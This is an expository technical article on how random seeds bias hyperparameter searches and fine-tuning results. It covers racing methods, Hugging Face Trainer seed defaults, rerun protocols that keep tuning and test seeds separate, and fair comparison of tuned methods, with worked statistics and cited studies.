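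A search can also select configurations that happen to pair well with the seed. Every new configuration at seed 42 gets a new cᵢ, so 1,000 trials at that seed are 1,000 chances of a lucky pairing, and two learning rates that differ in the third decimal place may count as separate chances. Fixing the seed makes this luck harder to notice because repeating the run on the same machine gives the same lucky score, so the score looks like a property of the configuration.

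### One seed, ten seeds or a hundred

Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter demonstrated this kind of tuning in *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration*, using a program called Saps rather than a language model. Saps searches for a way to make a long logical formula true by changing one variable at a time, partly at random, and its parameters control how it chooses the variable. The researchers tuned these parameters with SMAC, a Bayesian search tool, and scored each setting by the average number of steps Saps needed. Unlike running time, the number of steps is always the same for a given seed and parameters.

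Eggensperger and colleagues tuned and tested on a single formula, so the tuning and test runs differed only in their seeds. In three versions of the experiment, SMAC scored each configuration on a fixed set of 1, 10 or 100 seeds. In the fourth, SMAC followed its normal procedure, which sets the number of seeds for each configuration. They ran each version ten times, then tested the recommended configurations on 1,000 seeds that SMAC had not used.

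With one seed, SMAC improved quickly and reached the lowest tuning cost of all four versions, but it lost this advantage on the test seeds. With 10 or 100 seeds, it improved more slowly and generalised better. SMAC's normal procedure was fast and generalised best.

A simple model shows how misleading the best step count from tuning can be. Suppose every configuration needs M steps on average, and the number of steps follows an exponential distribution, so very short runs are fairly common. If someone tries 100 configurations on one seed each, the best result will be about M/100. With 10 seeds per configuration, the best average will be a little under 0.4·M, and with 100 seeds about 0.76·M. In each case, the winner will need M steps on average on new seeds, because all the configurations are equally good.

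Fine-tuning scores vary much less than that. A classifier can't be a hundred times more accurate by luck, so the damage from tuning on one seed will usually be smaller than it was for Saps. The experiment also covers only one solver and one formula. It is still useful for fine-tuning because it isolates the mechanism: only the seed could have caused the gap between tuning and testing. Eggensperger and colleagues add that a configuration that doesn't generalise to new seeds probably won't generalise to new problems either, so trying new seeds is an early warning that takes little compute.

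### How racing allocates seeds

SMAC's normal procedure belongs to a family of methods called racing. A race spends few runs on configurations that look bad and many on those that look good. In SMAC it works roughly like this:

1. The tool keeps a current best configuration, which it has already run on several seeds.
2. A new configuration gets one run, on a seed that the current best has already used. If its result is worse, the tool drops it.
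3. If it does at least as well, it gets more of the same seeds, usually doubling the number each time, and the tool compares the two again.
4. It becomes the new current best only after it has run on all the seeds of the old one and is still ahead.
5. The current best also keeps getting extra runs on fresh seeds.

Step 5 protects against luck because a configuration that leads through a lucky seed has to keep its lead on new seeds, and its average falls towards its true value as they are added. Step 2 saves computation because most configurations get only one run. Both sides of each comparison use the same seeds, so the shared luck b cancels here too.

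Another tool, irace, compares a whole group of candidates at once. It runs them on one problem after another, applies a statistical test to their rankings, and drops those that are clearly behind. It then draws new candidates similar to the survivors and repeats the process.

A researcher can run a simple race by hand. With a budget of 30 runs, they could train 12 configurations on one seed, the best six on a second seed, and the best three on four more. That takes 12 + 6 + 12 = 30 runs, and the three finalists get six seeds each. Spreading the runs evenly would give each configuration only two or three seeds.

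Early elimination can drop the better configuration when the noise is large. If one configuration is a point better than another and each score has a standard deviation of 2 points, the better one loses a single-seed comparison 36% of the time. With six seeds, that falls to 19%. Failed runs add to the problem, because a configuration whose first run fails is eliminated. On small GLUE tasks, it is therefore better to start with three seeds and compare the medians. If a fifth of runs fail, the median of three comes from a failed run only about 10% of the time. The log should still show the failures, since a configuration that fails a fifth of the time is a poor one to recommend.

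A race can also make things worse. In one example, which Eggensperger and colleagues call a rare worst case, SMAC's recommended configuration became worse even on the tuning problems. SMAC had switched to new configurations after running on only some of those problems, which were a misleading sample.

The configuration that wins a race still has an inflated score, because its average includes the early runs that helped it survive.

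### Should the researcher tune the seed?

Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, argues that researchers should optimise the seed like any other hyperparameter. The seed decides where training starts and can have a large effect on the result. Nobody can predict which seed will be good, so the sensible method is to try several at random and keep the one with the best validation score. A researcher who doesn't do this will underestimate what the model can achieve, just as they would if they left the learning rate untuned. Bethard cites Dodge and colleagues, whose best BERT runs beat the published scores of newer models.

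The paper sorts the uses of seeds in language-processing research into five types and calls three of them safe: picking the best of several seeds, combining the votes of models trained on different seeds, and measuring how sensitive a model is to its seed. The two risky types are using a single fixed seed and comparing models by varying only the seed.

To see how common each type is, Bethard searched the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, in June 2021 for articles containing both "random seed" and "neural network". The site returned at most 100 results, and 85 of them were suitable articles published between 2015 and 2021.

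| Use of the seed | Bethard's verdict | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best seed | Safe | 12 |
| Combining models | Safe | 13 |
| Measuring sensitivity | Safe | 12 |
| One fixed seed | Risky | 24 |
| Comparing models over seeds only | Risky | 24 |

That makes 48 risky articles out of 85, or 56%, with no sign of improvement over the years. Bethard considers the estimate conservative because articles that never mention a seed probably used a single fixed one. The sample is small, and one person did the sorting. The larger problem is that the total depends on accepting the five verdicts, and half of the risky articles followed a practice that many other researchers recommend.

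Eggensperger and colleagues describe tuning the seed as the extreme case of fixing it, with an even stronger risk of a result that doesn't generalise. By that standard, the 12 articles that picked the best seed would be suspect as well as the 24 that used a fixed seed, 36 in total. They concede in a footnote that an optimised seed could work well if everyone used it in all future experiments and there were many problems to tune on, but they believe the potential for misuse outweighs any benefit.

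Bethard objects that a single fixed seed will make the score too low, while Eggensperger and colleagues object that it will make the score too high. Either can be right, depending on how the researcher uses the seed. If the researcher picks a seed and a configuration in advance and trains once, the score is an unbiased draw from the possible results and will usually be lower than the best of several runs. Tuning 30 configurations on that seed and reporting the best score inflates the result.

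Much of the disagreement comes from what happens after tuning. People run a logic solver again on every new problem, normally with a new seed, so any luck with the old seed is lost. They fine-tune a classifier once and then keep its weights, so if a lucky seed led to better weights, those weights remain better on new sentences.

The answer depends on whether the claim is about one trained model or a method. In the running example, when the noise comes from both the seed and the examples, the winner's 4.57-point lead consists of 0.91 points from the configuration, 2.74 from the seed and 0.91 from the examples. Someone who uses the saved model can expect to keep the 3.65 points from the configuration and the seed, but someone who trains a new model with the same configuration can expect to keep only 0.91.

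Bethard's advice is sound when the goal is a single model. A company that needs one classifier for customer emails should train several and keep the best, provided it measures the final score on examples it didn't use to choose the model, as *BERT* did with GLUE's hidden test set. The company should save the model's weights, since the seed may not recreate the model.

The advice to tune the seed fails when the goal is to evaluate a method. A learning rate of 0.00002 is useful to other people because it tends to work on similar tasks, but seed 17 is not, since on their data it is just another random draw. The best score also keeps rising as more seeds are tried, so an architecture has no fixed best score for tuning to find. Zheng and colleagues compare methods for learning from a few examples in *FewNLU*, so they report averages over seeds. Bethard objects, in an argument about how to compare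 two methods, that varying only the seed samples too narrow a range of the results a method can produce.

The gain from tuning a seed may be small even for a single model. In *Applying a Pre-trained Language Model to Spanish Twitter Humor Prediction*, Farzin, Czapla and Howard (2019) treated the seed as a hyperparameter in their entry to a contest in recognising funny tweets. They trained the final classifier with 20 different seeds, ran five-fold cross-validation for each, and used the seed with the best average validation score for their submission.

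Farzin and colleagues tried 20 seeds, and the validation F1 ranged from about 82.0 to 82.5. The best seed scored 82.54 on validation and 80.99 on the 6,000 test tweets, where the first seed they had tried scored 80.83. Trying 20 seeds raised test F1 by 0.16 points, but the model classified about two fewer tweets correctly. An F1 gain that small could easily be chance. They suggest that a longer search would probably find a better seed, but their results leave little room for one.

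Picking the best of 20 scores that all lie within half a point of one another can't have added much more than a few tenths, so most of the 1.55-point drop from validation to test must have another cause, such as earlier decisions made on the same data or harder tweets in the test set. The seeds may have differed so little because the contest data contained 24,000 labelled tweets. Seeds matter more on RTE, which has a tenth as much training data, but its validation set of 277 examples makes it harder to tell a better model from one that scored higher by chance.

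### What common tools do by default

Many researchers use whichever design their software sets by default. In Hugging Face's Trainer, the design depends on whether the researcher writes a search space, the list of hyperparameters and ranges to try.

Hugging Face's official guide, *Hyperparameter search*, gives an example search space with a learning rate and a batch size. A researcher who copies it uses the same seed in every trial, because the Trainer resets to its seed, 42 by default, before each one. SBERT, a library for models that turn sentences into vectors, lists the same default on its settings page, *Training Arguments*, so it also affects people who never use the Trainer directly.

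If a researcher doesn't define a search space, Hugging Face's default search varies the seed along with the learning rate, the number of epochs and the batch size. The guide lists only the last three, but a July 2026 copy of the source code also includes the seed, with a range of 1 to 40, in the default spaces for all three search tools that the Trainer can call (Optuna, Ray Tune and Weights & Biases). Hugging Face's code for launching searches uses these default spaces. An older version already included the seed in its Optuna defaults.

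So a researcher who relies on the guide may believe that the search tunes three hyperparameters when it also tunes a fourth, the seed. The Trainer returns the winning trial's hyperparameters, and Hugging Face advises applying them and retraining. If the seed is among them, the retrained model gets the same seed that helped the configuration win. Retraining on the same data will then tend to reproduce the inflated score, which looks like confirmation. The researcher can avoid this by defining the search space explicitly, without the seed, or at least by deleting the seed from the winning settings before retraining. Printing the hyperparameters of the first few trials shows whether the search includes the seed.

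The Ray Tune default draws the seed from a continuous range, so a trial may get a seed of 17.3, which has to become a whole number before training can use it. The search tool's log may therefore show a different seed from the one the run used.

The guide also says that every trial begins from the same initial weights. This is true of its example, which loads a complete model with a pretrained output layer, but not of a classifier with a new final layer if the seed changes between trials.

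Even with a fixed seed, a new layer's starting weights can vary if the code creates the model before setting the seed. In the forum thread *Multiple training will give exactly the same result*, a user trained the same model four times in a loop and got F1 scores of 0.776, 0.580, 0.580 and 0.580. The code created each model before passing it to the Trainer, which set the seed. The first model's new layer therefore started with arbitrary weights, while the later models got theirs from random numbers that followed from the Trainer's seed. The two sets of starting weights led to scores almost 20 points apart.

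In that loop the last three runs agreed only because they all used the same settings. In a search, each trial would use a different quantity of random numbers, depending on its batch size and number of epochs. The random sequence would carry on from one trial to the next, so the starting weights of each model's new layer would depend on the configuration before it. The usual remedy is to give the Trainer a `model_init` function that builds the model, instead of a finished model. According to Hugging Face's *Trainer* reference, each training call then starts from a new instance. Setting the seed immediately before creating each model also works.

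Two further defaults affect whether a recorded seed can reproduce a run. The Trainer has a separate seed for data order, which equals the main seed unless the researcher sets it, according to the documentation quoted in *If I specify the set_seed in the trainer utility*. Changing the main seed therefore changes both by default. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the set_seed function seeds Python, NumPy and PyTorch but leaves PyTorch's deterministic algorithms off because they can slow training.

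With PyTorch's deterministic algorithms off, three of the four attention implementations it lists may compute slightly different gradients when a run is repeated on the same machine. None of the four has this problem when a finished model only makes predictions, so saved weights are a safer record of a good model than its seed. Researchers who need exact repeats can turn the deterministic algorithms on, but the warn-only setting isn't enough, because PyTorch then prints a warning and still uses operations that don't repeat.

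### What to log for each trial

A log makes it possible to say afterwards which seeds the search used, to repeat a suspicious run, and to count how many chances the winner had. It costs almost nothing, as most of it is a few lines of text per trial. Each entry should contain:

- Every seed, with the value that the run really used. That means the training seed, the data seed, and the seed that split the data if the split was random. The seed of the search tool's own sampler belongs in the log once for the whole search.
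- All the hyperparameters, including those that the search didn't vary. An unlisted default may be why Dodge and colleagues and Mosbach and colleagues measured such different noise on CoLA.
- The versions of PyTorch, of the training library and of the GPU software, plus an identifier for the exact state of the researcher's own code.
- The type and number of GPUs, the numerical precision, the attention implementation, and whether deterministic algorithms were on. For training on several GPUs, the number of data-loading processes matters too, because Hugging Face's code uses it to calculate their seeds.
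- The score after every evaluation, and the exact quantity that the search tried to improve. By default, Hugging Face uses the loss if the researcher defines no metrics and otherwise adds all the metrics together, which can be a strange thing to optimise.
- The exact command that started the run.

The last item can matter more than it seems. While developing SMAC, Eggensperger and colleagues found that a solver's running time changed by up to 20% depending on whether the command gave a full or short path to the input file. The longer text shifted the program's data in memory. The solver took the same number of steps with both paths, so the difference wouldn't have affected a search that limited steps, but it could have led a search that limited time to choose the wrong configuration.

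Trials that crashed, ran out of memory or learned nothing should also stay in the log. Eggensperger and colleagues recommend giving a crashed run the worst possible score, because a search that doesn't detect crashes can return a configuration that causes them. In fine-tuning, a large batch size may crash on some GPUs but not others. If the search silently retries or skips those trials, the log will show fewer attempts than the researcher made.

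## Rerunning the chosen configuration

A search ends with one configuration and a search score that is probably too high. The remedy is to train the configuration again with new seeds and report those results. The rerun score is free of luck with the search seeds only if nothing about the reruns depends on scores the researcher has already seen, so the order of the steps matters:

1. Freeze the configuration. Write down every hyperparameter, the number of epochs and the rule for choosing a checkpoint, and delete the seed if the search tool stored it among the settings.
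2. Write down the list of reporting seeds before starting any rerun. None of them should appear in the search log.
3. Train the configuration once with each seed.
4. Score each finished model once on the reporting set. If training needs a stopping point, choose it on the selection set.
5. Report every run, including the ones that failed.

If the rerun scores are lower than hoped and the researcher adjusts the learning rate in response, the reporting seeds have become search seeds, and the next reruns need a new list. This is easy to do without noticing. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), a study of seeds in computer vision, suggests that researchers who keep adjusting a model by trial and error may be unintentionally searching for a lucky seed.

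If a rerun crashes because of a power cut or a full disk, the researcher can start again with the same seed or resume from a checkpoint. Resuming gives the same result only if the checkpoint includes the state of the random number generators. Bouthillier and colleagues saved these states and tested their code by interrupting runs after every epoch and resuming them. These and their other repeat tests uncovered many bugs. But a run that diverged or learned nothing belongs in the average, because that is a result of the configuration.

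Leaving out a bad run can noticeably inflate the average. If training noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, dropping the worst of five runs raises the expected average by about 0.6 points.

### How reruns can still mislead

Many papers rerun the chosen configuration with a single seed, usually 42. *TLoRA* (2026), which tests a LoRA variant on GLUE, fixes the seed at 42 "to ensure reproducibility" and reports one run per experiment because of limited computing power. *Energy- and Memory-Efficient PEFT Methods for Personalized On-Device SLMs on Consumer GPUs* (2026) also uses 42 for every run, for reproducibility. A fixed seed helps other people repeat the run, but the score is still only one of many the configuration can produce. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds, a single run lands more than 2 points from the configuration's average about one time in three.

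Seed 42 is also the Trainer's default, so a final run with it may repeat the winning run of the search.

*Learning the Cue or Learning the Word?* (2026), a study of metaphor detection, trained ten models with different seeds. Seeds 42 and 5555 tied for the median F1 score, and the researchers chose 42 as representative because it did better on validation data. They then trained on a filtered dataset using only seed 42, reasoning that any drop in performance would come from the filtering and not from a less stable seed. But a seed that gave a typical result on one training set needn't do so on another, because the examples and their order have changed, so the filtered run is a single new draw. The ten original runs varied little, so this probably distorted the comparison only slightly, but running all ten seeds on both datasets would have shown whether it did.

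Another mistake is to add seeds until one run matches the search score. In the earlier RTE example, the configuration averages 80% but scored 83% in the search. If the noise is 2 points, a rerun has about a 7% chance of reaching 83% or more. A researcher who tries ten seeds has about an even chance of reaching 83% at least once, and may conclude that the other nine runs went wrong.

Adding seeds can bias the result even when the researcher reports them all. Suppose the researcher runs five seeds, stops if their average is above some target, and otherwise runs five more and reports the average of all ten. If the target equals the configuration's true average, the reported figure is about 0.2 points too high in expectation. If the researcher instead reports whichever group of five has the higher average, the figure is 0.5 points too high in expectation. Fixing the list of seeds in advance prevents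 both biases.

Reusing the winning run's seed when rerunning the chosen configuration biases the reported average upward. In the running example, where the search tried 30 configurations with one seed each, the winning run scored 3.65 points above its configuration's true average. If all the noise comes from the seed and the run repeats exactly, including that run makes a five-seed average about 0.7 points too high (3.65/5). The excess is 1.2 points with three seeds and 0.2 with 20.

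An error of 0.7 points is smaller than the 0.9-point standard error of a five-seed average, but it always raises the reported score. Averaging results over eight tasks reduces the random error to about 0.3 points and leaves the 0.7-point error unchanged.

A seed's luck carries over less when the rerun differs from the original run. A different GPU, a library that doesn't repeat its operations exactly, or extra training data (some researchers add the selection set back in after the search) can make the old seed act almost like a new one. These differences don't reliably remove the luck, so an unused seed is the safer choice, and it takes no extra compute.

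*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* points out that discarding the search runs wastes computation. However, if a researcher has 30 search runs and five reruns, counting the winning search run as a sixth rerun brings the bias back, because the researcher picked the configuration for that run's high score.

Varying only the starting weights understates the spread, mainly because the data split stays fixed. Bouthillier and colleagues found that initialisation generally produced less than half the variance that resampling the data did, so a standard deviation over initialisation seeds is generally at most about 70% of the one over resampled data. Fixing the data order has little effect, as Dodge and colleagues got almost the same spread on RTE with the order held constant.

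Rerunning a configuration with new seeds also doesn't correct for luck in the validation examples. *Beyond Hate* (2026), a study of content moderation, tried 18 configurations for each task and training setup, reran the best with five seeds, and reported the average on the same validation split used to choose that configuration. The averages therefore keep any advantage the configuration had on those examples. The reruns did show that one of the two models varied much more than the other, mainly because a few of its runs produced answers that the researchers could not turn into labels. They don't count this as a systematic weakness of the model, but someone who has to deploy it would probably want to know how often it happens.

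### Tuning seeds and test seeds in reinforcement learning

*Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) provides the most direct evidence for keeping tuning seeds separate from test seeds. Eimer and colleagues tuned two standard learning algorithms on two small control tasks, using random search, DEHB (which trains many configurations briefly and continues only the promising ones) and PB2 (which trains a group of models in parallel and adjusts their hyperparameters during training). Each search method had a budget of ten full training runs. They scored every configuration on 1, 3, 5 or 10 tuning seeds, then tested the winner on seeds the search had not used.

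The table gives the results for one of the tasks, Acrobot, in which the program has to swing up a jointed arm. The figures are costs averaged over repeated searches, so lower is better.

| Tuning seeds | Random search, tuning seeds | Random search, test seeds | DEHB, tuning seeds | DEHB, test seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 136.8 | 70.6 | 341.3 |
| 3 | 88.2 | 98.8 | 76.2 | 381.1 |
| 5 | 89.2 | 116.8 | 79.3 | 465.1 |
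| 10 | 108.3 | 100.1 | 156.0 | 464.8 |

The random search columns roughly match what selection inflation would predict. With one tuning seed, the chosen configuration's cost was 59 higher on the test seeds than on the tuning seed. With three tuning seeds the gap was 11, and with ten it disappeared.

DEHB's results are harder to explain. Its best configurations had test costs more than four times their tuning costs when it used one seed, and the gap was even larger with five. An attempt at Acrobot ends after 500 steps, so if a run either succeeds at a cost of about 79 or fails at 500, a cost of 465 means that only about one test run in twelve succeeded. The chance that such a configuration succeeds on all five tuning seeds is about one in 250,000, so a search of this size is very unlikely to find one by luck. Something other than the seeds probably differed between tuning and testing. Eimer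 and colleagues treat the whole gap as a failure to generalise across seeds, so their DEHB figures probably overstate the effect of seeds alone.

They also found that using more than three tuning seeds often made the test results worse, and they take this as a sign that averaging over many seeds makes the search problem harder. The evidence is noisy. On the second task, Pendulum, random search had a test cost of 159 with three tuning seeds, 398 with five and 150 with ten. The standard deviation with five seeds was 486, so one or two bad searches probably produced the high average.

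In a larger experiment, Eimer and colleagues tuned on five seeds and tested on ten new ones, using simulated robots and video games. Random search with a larger budget overfitted the tuning seeds on the robot tasks, and on one game PB2 did about five times worse on the test seeds. Separate test seeds are therefore still necessary when tuning on five seeds. Eimer and colleagues recommend tuning on at least five seeds in reinforcement learning, and their checklist for authors includes listing the tuning and test seeds, for example 0 to 4 for tuning and 5 to 9 for testing.

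The rule also applies to fine-tuning, but the size of the gap does not carry over. In reinforcement learning, the seed affects which situations arise during training, and so the data the program learns from. In fine-tuning, every run uses the same labelled examples, and a stable recipe's scores vary by a point or two. The closest equivalent is a small task on which some runs fail completely, like RTE with BERT's original optimiser. There too, a configuration can look good on the search seed and fail on many of the others. Keeping the seed lists separate takes no extra computation in either field, since a rerun with seed 5 takes as much as one with seed 0.

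### One search or many

Reruns measure only how well the chosen configuration does on average. Papers often make the wider claim that a method reaches a certain score after tuning. Bouthillier and colleagues compare two ways of estimating a method's average score after tuning.

They call the expensive one the ideal estimator. It repeats the whole experiment k times, and each repetition works as follows:

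1. Draw new seeds for training and for the search tool, and split the data at random into a part for tuning and a part for testing.
2. Run a complete search of T trials on the tuning part.
3. Train a model with the winning hyperparameters on the whole tuning part.
4. Score it on the test part.

The estimate is the average of the k scores, so if one score has variance σ², the estimate has variance σ²/k. The procedure takes roughly k × T training runs.

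The biased estimator, as they call the inexpensive one, runs the search only once. It then repeats the split, the training and the scoring k times with the same hyperparameters, which takes about k + T training runs. Its average has variance

Var = V/k + ((k − 1)/k)·ρ·V

where V is the variance of a single rerun's score and ρ is the average correlation between the scores of two reruns. The first term shrinks with more reruns, as in the ideal estimator. The second approaches ρ·V and stays there.

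The reruns' scores are correlated because they share a configuration and sometimes a data split. If the search happened to pick a mediocre configuration, every rerun scores lower than the method usually would, and averaging them can't reveal this. If the reruns also share a data split, an easy test set raises all of their scores. When V is about the same as σ², even an unlimited number of reruns gives an estimate only about as precise as 1/ρ full repetitions would, or two repetitions if the correlation ρ is 0.5.

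Bouthillier and colleagues measured this on their five problems by repeating the biased estimator 20 times with up to 100 reruns each. They varied only the initialisation in one version, only the data split in another, and everything except the search in a third. Varying only the initialisation was equivalent to at most about two full repetitions, even on RTE, where it helped most. Varying the data split was equivalent to between two and ten, depending on the problem, and varying everything except the search was equivalent to between two and 100.

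Changing more of the seeds between reruns makes the estimated average score more precise. Individual scores vary more, but they no longer share one arbitrary split or data order, so their errors cancel better. This takes no extra computation, because every rerun is a full training run whichever seeds change.

With k = 100, the ideal estimator took 1,070 hours of computation and the biased one took 21 (a ratio of about 51). Bouthillier and colleagues conclude that one search followed by fully randomised reruns is a good compromise. The same figures are a strong argument against varying only the initialisation. One full repetition takes about 10.7 hours, so two take about as long as 100 reruns. If those times hold for RTE, 100 reruns that vary only the initialisation there take about as long as running the whole experiment twice and give the same precision.

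Bouthillier and colleagues recommend giving each source of randomness its own new seed in every run. They note that setting no seeds is the simplest way to randomise everything, but setting them lets other people repeat the runs. In Hugging Face's Trainer, a new main seed doesn't change a data split that the researcher made beforehand, so the split needs its own new seed.

### What reruns cannot show

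Rerunning the chosen configuration, however many times, doesn't show what a second search would have found. In the running example, noise leads each search to a different configuration, so the winner's true quality varies between searches with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. The table shows the typical error (standard deviation) for each of the two questions a researcher might ask.

| Reruns or repetitions | Average of this configuration, from reruns | Average result of such a search, from reruns | Average result of such a search, from full repetitions | Training runs: reruns | Training runs: full repetitions |
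|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 31 | 31 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 1.28 | 0.98 | 35 | 155 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 1.02 | 0.49 | 50 | 620 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.22 | 130 | 3,100 |

With 20 reruns, the researcher knows this configuration's average to within about half a point, but the typical result of the search only to within a point. Another 80 reruns barely improve the estimate of the search's typical result. In this example, unlimited reruns would make that estimate about as precise as six full repetitions of the search would.

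The second and third columns suit different claims. Researchers who recommend a learning rate of 0.00002 for a particular model need only the average result of that configuration, and it is misleading to call reruns that estimate this average "biased". Researchers who claim that a new adapter beats an old one after tuning both need to know how much the tuning varies.

A longer search may not reduce this variation. Bouthillier and colleagues ran 20 independent searches with each search method, and the spread between searches had mostly settled before 50 trials. They expect different results in larger search spaces.

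### How many reruns

If scores across seeds have a standard deviation of s, the average of k reruns has a standard error of s/√k, so quadrupling the number of reruns halves the standard error. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error is 0.9 points for five reruns and 0.45 for 20.

With few seeds, a 95% interval extends more than two standard errors on either side of the mean, because the researcher has to estimate the spread from the same runs. The table gives the interval for a measured spread of 2 points.

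| Reruns | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.15 | ± 5.0 |
| 5 | 0.89 | ± 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.63 | ± 1.4 |
| 20 | 0.45 | ± 0.9 |

Three reruns, the usual number in papers on large models, therefore give a poor estimate of a configuration's average unless the spread is small. Dodge and colleagues measured a spread of 0.28 points on SST, where three reruns would be enough for most purposes. On RTE, 10 is a reasonable minimum and 20 is better.

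The possibility of failed runs can justify more reruns. If a fifth of a configuration's runs fail, five reruns will include no failures about one time in three, and 20 reruns will include none about one time in 90. A researcher who sees no failures in five runs should not describe the configuration as stable.

After enough seeds, most of the remaining error comes from which examples are in the reporting set, and more seeds don't reduce that error. With a reporting set as small as RTE's 277 validation examples, labelling or holding out more examples improves the estimate more than a 21st seed.

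### Papers that kept the seeds apart

Several 2026 papers state which seeds they used to choose a configuration and which to report results. Few involve fine-tuning a language model, but the protocols apply directly to it.

Flax (2026), in *A Biophysically-Inspired Feedback Controller for Multi-Class Cache Fairness*, tuned rules for deciding which data a language-model server should keep in memory. Each search ran 100 trials in Optuna and scored every trial on seeds 0 and 1. Flax then evaluated the best setting once on seeds 2 to 9, without further tuning or replacing any seeds. The seeds generate artificial streams of requests, so a new seed also means new test data, and the protocol removes luck with both the seed and the examples. When fine-tuning uses a fixed set of labelled examples, new seeds remove only luck with the seed.

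Flax uses only two tuning seeds and acknowledges a real risk of overfitting. As a check, its main claim applies only if the scores on the test seeds are within one or two percentage points of those on the tuning seeds. Flax also found that two versions of the method differed by one to four points at three of the four settings tested, and attributed this to variation between searches. That may be right, but Flax ran only one search for each version and setting, so the eight test seeds can't show how much results vary between searches.

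Jin and Li (2026), in *The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks*, studied small networks that add and remove their own units during training. They made every choice using seeds 0 to 4, froze those choices, and then ran each comparison once on five seeds that no tuning run had used. Before those runs, they wrote down the main metrics and the thresholds for judging them, and they mark any later reading of the results as unplanned. They acknowledge that every result rests on five seeds, with no further confirmation.

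They discard a run as invalid if a layer grows to its storage limit, loses all its units or produces non-finite numbers. Setting such a rule in advance is much better than dropping runs after seeing the scores. But the rule still removes runs in which the method failed, so readers also need to know how many it removed.

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, which compares LoRA and full fine-tuning for detecting unsafe prompts, is the closest of these papers to an ordinary fine-tuning project. Its researchers used the validation split only to search for learning rates, not to stop training or choose checkpoints. They trained most combinations of model and method with 15 seeds, and the two most elaborate with nine, then scored the trained models on 1,709 test prompts. Before scoring, they removed 219 test prompts that also appeared in the training data, 34 of which had a different label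 there.

*When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) examines how to choose hyperparameters for an image or text classifier that will face a kind of data missing from its training set. It uses both approaches that Bouthillier and colleagues describe. In the later of its two studies, Zaveri scored 64 configurations with three seeds for each task, chose among them by a rule fixed beforehand, and trained the chosen ones with five different seeds. The median standard deviation of the final runs was 2.3 points on one dataset and 1.2 on the other, which gives standard errors of about 1.0 and 0.5 points for a five-seed mean.

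One follow-up analysis compared configurations chosen by an alternative rule with those chosen by ordinary validation. In 10 of the 12 tasks where the two choices differed, the alternative rule's configuration won under some of the five seeds and lost under others. If Zaveri had used a single seed, such as 42, the winner in those 10 tasks would have depended on the choice of seed.

The earlier study repeated the entire search ten times for each task and method, with 100 configurations per search and one final training run at the end of each. This is close to the ideal estimator, except that the data splits stayed the same. Even after averaging over four tasks, the results of the best-performing search method had a standard deviation between repetitions of 2.1 points on the image dataset and 0.4 on the text dataset. The study took 64,000 training runs for two datasets, which was feasible for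 Zaveri because each run lasted only 200 updates. For a model that takes an hour to fine-tune, the same design would need more than seven years on one GPU.

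## Comparing two methods after tuning

Reruns give a fair score for one configuration. Papers usually compare that score with another method's, and the comparison is fair only if both scores come from the same procedure.

Suppose methods A and B are identical, and a researcher searches 30 configurations of each under the conditions of the running example. Each search finds a configuration that is truly about 0.91 points better than the average one. If the researcher reports A's best search score, which is 4.57 points above the average configuration, but B's rerun average, which is 0.91 above it, A seems 3.65 points better. Selection inflation raises A's score in every search, so A would lead nearly every time, and repeating the experiment would seem to confirm the result.

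Eimer and colleagues warn against reporting scores from the tuning seeds for one's own method and scores from the test seeds for the baselines. This mistake is easy to make by accident, for example by copying the new method's score from the search log and rerunning only the baseline.

Unequal tuning also favours the method that was tuned more, and reruns remove only part of that advantage. The table gives the average gap, in points, between two identical methods for the running example and for the reverse case, where configurations differ by more than the noise.

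| Trials for A and B | Scores reported | Gap if t = 1, s = 2 | Gap if t = 2, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 30 | A's search score, B's rerun average | 3.65 | 0.91 |
| 100 and 10 | Both search scores | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| 100 and 10 | Both rerun averages | 0.43 | 1.73 |
| 30 and 1 | Both rerun averages | 0.91 | 3.65 |

In the last row, B is a baseline trained with one arbitrary configuration. Its average over reruns is a fair estimate of that configuration's performance, but the gap between the two methods comes entirely from the tuning.

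### Giving both methods the same chance

Under-tuned baselines are common in work on LoRA. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, checked 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 presented results under a fixed learning rate. Only one considered learning rate, batch size and rank together. They then tuned plain LoRA and nine variants on four models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters. When they trained the smallest model on mathematics problems, the best accuracies of all ten methods were within 0.84 points of each other. But the methods reached those accuracies at very different learning rates. PiSSA, which uses different starting weights, did best at about a tenth of plain LoRA's best learning rate. Any single learning rate would therefore have made some methods look better than others.

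Each of these accuracies is the highest point on a curve of three-run averages, so selection inflates it somewhat, but that is true of every method. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) similarly found, in more than 3,000 experiments on 22 tasks, that plain LoRA with suitable hyperparameters matched or beat most of its variants.

Eimer and colleagues recommend giving the new method and the baselines the same tuning budget, search space and test seeds. If nobody knows how the baseline was tuned, they prefer retuning it. If the budget is measured in hours instead of trials, the hardware has to be comparable too.

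Giving both methods the same number of trials isn't enough for a fair comparison if the search range suits only one of them. A range centred on plain LoRA's best learning rate could miss PiSSA's. The range should be wide enough that each method's best value lies well inside it, and if the best value found for either method is at the edge, that is a reason to widen the range for both. A method with an extra hyperparameter also has a larger space to search with the same number of trials. This is a drawback of using the method, so the comparison can fairly include it.

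### Comparing distributions instead of single scores

In language processing, the practice of comparing whole distributions of scores goes back largely to Reimers and Gurevych (2017), in *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*. They reran two systems that find names of people, places and organisations in text. Ma and Hovy had published an F1 score of 91.21 for their system and concluded that it significantly improved on the system of Lample and colleagues, which had scored 90.94. Reimers and Gurevych ran Ma and Hovy's system with 86 seeds and Lample and colleagues' system with 41. The medians were 90.64 and 90.81 respectively, so the ranking reversed, and the difference between the distributions was statistically significant. The best of the 86 runs of Ma and Hovy's system scored 91.00, below the published 91.21.

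The main difference between the two designs was how they represented the letters of a word. When Reimers and Gurevych compared those two representations with everything else held equal, they found no significant difference on this task. Even the corrected ranking therefore applies only to the two specific implementations and can't be attributed to how they represent letters.

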